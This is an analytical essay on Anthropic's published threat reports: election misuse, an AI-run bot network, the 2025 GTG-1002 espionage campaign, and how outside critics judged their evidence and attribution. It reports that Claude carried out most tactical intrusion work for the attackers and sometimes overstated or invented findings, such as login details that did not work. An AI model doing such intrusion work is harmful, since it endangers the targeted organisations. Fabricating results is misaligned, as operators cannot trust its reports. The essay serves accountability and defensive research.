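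News coverage that month was more alarming but did not identify a campaign run with Claude. In the Bloomberg story *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported that US adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda abroad. Officials and researchers feared that the same methods would be used against the midterms, but it was not clear that this was happening. In the best-documented incident, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

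On 3 December, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had "remained rare". More than 5 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in October. Almost any misuse would look rare among that many ordinary questions, and an influence operation doesn't need many accounts. The one in Bangui had used a single Claude account to supply a radio station every day.

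## How did outsiders judge the reports?

Outsiders have mostly praised Anthropic for publishing threat reports and complained that they could verify little of what the reports said. The complaints were strongest about the November 2025 report on espionage. Although that report does not concern elections, some of the complaints also apply to the report on the bot network.

### Credit for disclosure

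The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has graded AI companies on safety since December 2024. Its staff gather public documents and survey answers, and a panel of experts awards the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall in the institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the best of seven companies, and an A- for information sharing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the evidence for the index's indicator on threat reports. It includes one "comprehensive misuse report" from Anthropic (the April post about the bot network) and seven from OpenAI. OpenAI's total should probably be six, because a report on an Iranian influence operation appears under both May and August 2024. When the Future of Life Institute updated this evidence in November 2025, it credited Anthropic with publishing such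 reports "regularly", based on two reports.

The Institute also looked for a set procedure for reporting serious incidents, which would be stricter than threat reports, where the company chooses the cases and the date. It found no information about such a procedure at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For comparison, it cited the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

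Anthropic again ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), with a C+ overall and a B+ for information sharing. The Institute listed regular reports on malicious use among OpenAI's highlights but not among Anthropic's. It had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, during a ten-month gap between Anthropic's reports.

These grades are weak evidence about the threat reports. In 2026 the information-sharing grade combined ten indicators, up from six a year earlier, including whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and how it engages with proposed regulation. The drop from A- to B+ may therefore have nothing to do with misuse. The panel also graded whether companies disclosed information, but did not investigate whether the disclosures were accurate.

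Forrester, a research and advisory firm, defended the reports more directly after the November dispute. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argued that security companies rarely admit to their own breaches unless forced. It also argued that only the company running a model can see how attackers use it, so defenders would have no such evidence without these reports. Forrester's analysts thought it unfair to hold AI companies to the standard of the best security firms. They conceded that the reports are marketing, because businesses hesitate to buy AI they don't trust and the reports show the seller catching criminals.

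Forrester argues well for publishing the reports, but less convincingly for judging them leniently. If only Anthropic can see what happened on Claude, nobody else can correct its mistakes, so it is more important for Anthropic to release the parts that others could check. Anthropic also invited comparison with security firms when it announced a first in the history of hacking.

### What Anthropic claimed in November 2025

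Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. In mid-September, it had detected a group it called GTG-1002 using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state.

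According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

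Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It said it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations.

### Could defenders use the report?

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. He saw no actionable intelligence in it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without indicators, other organisations cannot tell whether the same group attacked them.

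Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. This partly answers the objection, because large companies could act on the indicators and Anthropic could warn the targets it saw in its own records. But a victim that had no such agreement and did not appear in those records would have received neither the indicators nor a warning.

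Beaumont's two complaints conflict slightly. If existing defences already catch these techniques, the missing indicators matter less to defenders. But a company that blocks a familiar hacking tool still doesn't know who was using it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure, so that defenders could learn how such an attack unfolds. Publishing those would carry some risk, since other attackers could use a working prompt. The failures would have been safer to share, but Anthropic described them in only a few sentences.

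Anthropic offered the full report to the security community as help with strengthening its defences, so those readers had good reason to expect indicators such as internet addresses. Writing for a general audience could excuse leaving them out of the plain-language summary that Anthropic published alongside it.

### Who was behind the attack?

In the report, Anthropic attributed the activity to China without giving its grounds. Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, pointed this out within a day in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*. He noted that no government agency had publicly backed the attribution, but said that such confirmation often takes time and that its absence didn't make Anthropic wrong.

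Klein then gave CyberScoop some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more that he couldn't disclose. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders can't assess it without the details. The working hours are weak evidence because several countries share China's time zone, though the holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat.

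Some critics found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected them to build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The use of an American model is a poor reason to doubt the attribution. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described bans on ChatGPT accounts whose activity looked like work for Chinese intelligence. Those users wrote phishing emails and debugged malware with the chatbot, apparently because it saved them time.

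A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for the campaign that describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", a weaker claim than state sponsorship. Anthropic had "high confidence" in November 2025 that the group was state-sponsored, but in September 2026 it referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It gave no reason for the change, which may just be loose drafting.

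### How much of the work did Claude do?

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that he asked why Claude would give attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that is useful but did not make attackers much more capable.

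Tentler's question conflates how much of the work Claude did with how well it did it. Claude could have carried out 90 per cent of the steps and botched many of them, and the results are consistent with this. Bell calculated that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 per cent.

In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure of 80 to 90 per cent to "tactical" work, but in the shorter post that accompanied it, Anthropic applied the figure to "the campaign", which is a much bigger claim. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part had been building the software that directed Claude, which people had done. He added that the attack still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic.

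Two examples in the report show how much Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did at least 86 per cent of the work in both. But the person's minutes included the decisions to go ahead with an attack and to take the data, and the figures leave out the time people spent building the system.

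Anthropic also corrected a figure. It first wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", which made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was. The next day it publicly changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", but Bell had already repeated the original number in his column.

Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people is probably more informative than the percentage, because it describes a saving in labour, which most of the critics accepted AI could provide. Any general doubt that a model can do this kind of work is now out of date. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute described a later Anthropic model, Mythos, finding thousands of unknown software flaws and writing working attacks without human guidance. That makes the claim about an earlier Claude much less surprising, though it doesn't settle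 what that model did in September 2025.

### Was it marketing, or lobbying?

When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to hold back their competitors. According to The Stack, a technology news site, LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Daniel Card, a security specialist, called the report a marketing stunt.

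The report itself gives little support to LeCun's claim. In it, Anthropic did not ask for new laws or criticise open-source models. It recommended that security teams try using AI for defence and that companies share more information about threats. Anthropic has argued for AI regulation elsewhere, and a frightening case could help that argument, so it may have had the motive LeCun alleged. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had released the weights of many of its models for anyone to use.

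The charge that the report was marketing is stronger. Near the end, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that can do such damage because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, which is a sales argument whether or not it is true. But Anthropic also volunteered unflattering facts about Claude, which had helped spies break into companies and had made things up. A self-interested report can still be accurate, but checking this one requires the missing evidence.

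### Do the objections apply to the bot network?

The complaint about indicators applies more strongly to the April 2025 post. For an influence operation, the equivalent evidence would be the names of the fake accounts and some of their posts, and Anthropic published neither. In the espionage case, it could notify the targets privately because there were about 30 of them. But the bot network had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and the only practical way for Anthropic to warn those people was to publish the fake accounts' names.

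Private sharing between companies may also be less reliable for propaganda than for hacking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about threats, but the Future of Life Institute described the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced hacking. It probably doesn't cover paid comments about energy prices.

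The objection about attribution hardly applies to the influence operation, since Anthropic left the operator and clients unnamed and said it had not confirmed any link to a state. Doubts about autonomy apply less strongly, because Anthropic put no percentage on Claude's role as "orchestrator". Still, nobody outside the company can see how often the operator overruled Claude's choices.

OpenAI was publishing more of this evidence at the time. Its October 2025 report covers "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company. OpenAI named the operation's African news site, reproduced some of its posts and gave audience figures. The site's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have been shared more than four times. A YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them.

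Publishing names also let outsiders correct OpenAI. In 2024 it placed Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have partnered with the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited technical flaws to plant material on the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI reported this and withdrew its rating. Without published names, outsiders could not have corrected an assessment of the bot network in the same way.

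Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on hacking were more alike than Anthropic's critics suggested. OpenAI also shared indicators privately with industry partners, and its hacking cases include few technical traces. But OpenAI did connect its cases to public research by security firms. For example, one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages in a campaign that Volexity had documented with its own indicators.

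The same OpenAI report provides the only known outside support for Anthropic's account of the bot network. OpenAI wrote that it had linked the operation to the people behind "A2Z", an influence operation it had disrupted in 2024, and thanked Anthropic for "timely and detailed reporting" that made the connection possible. OpenAI did not publish its evidence or say whether it had used anything beyond the public post. If the link is right, the operator had already lost access to OpenAI's model and carried on with Anthropic's. The case also suggests that even a sparse report can help readers who have private records to compare it with.

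### What changed in September 2026?

Anthropic published far more evidence in its September 2026 report, which listed internet addresses, web domains or the names of malicious programs for several hacking groups. It does not appear to have listed any of these for a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about 50 organisations.

It also pointed to findings by others. One Russian espionage group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests malicious software, a method Microsoft had described in July, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's account of a surveillance vendor matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which worked from a leaked brochure. Such overlaps are good evidence that the operations were real, but much weaker evidence of what Claude contributed, which Microsoft and the journalists could not see.

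Reporting on the influence cases improved in the same way, though unevenly. Anthropic published domains, code repositories and fake accounts for the Malaysian operation, but it couldn't identify all the channels that had carried the Bangladeshi operation's videos. In one of the Russian state media cases, it found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. Anyone can look up the post, but only Anthropic can see the conversation in which Claude wrote it.

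The change is clearest in the cases involving influence businesses:

| | Anthropic, April 2025: bot network | OpenAI, October 2025: Stop News | Anthropic, September 2026: LKM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not named | Probably a Russian marketing company, not named | LKM Company, France |
| Accounts and sites | None | News site and its main X account | Sample of about 70 sites, with their X accounts |
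| Examples shown | None | Posts and video stills | Fake accounts and a fake news site |
| Audience | Number of real accounts engaged with | Followers, likes and views | "Little observable engagement", without figures |

Anthropic said the full list of LKM's sites and accounts was available separately. By then it was naming more of the people responsible than OpenAI had in the Stop News case, but it still gave fewer audience figures.

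The September report seems to have caused less argument than the one in November. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios two days after the September report, described five ways people had exploited Claude "for war, spying and repression". Its summary line mentioned an Iran-linked effort to target US naval forces. Specialists have at least used the material. Malpedia, a threat library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, indexes 37 of the groups in the report, so researchers who encounter one elsewhere can compare their findings with the report's.
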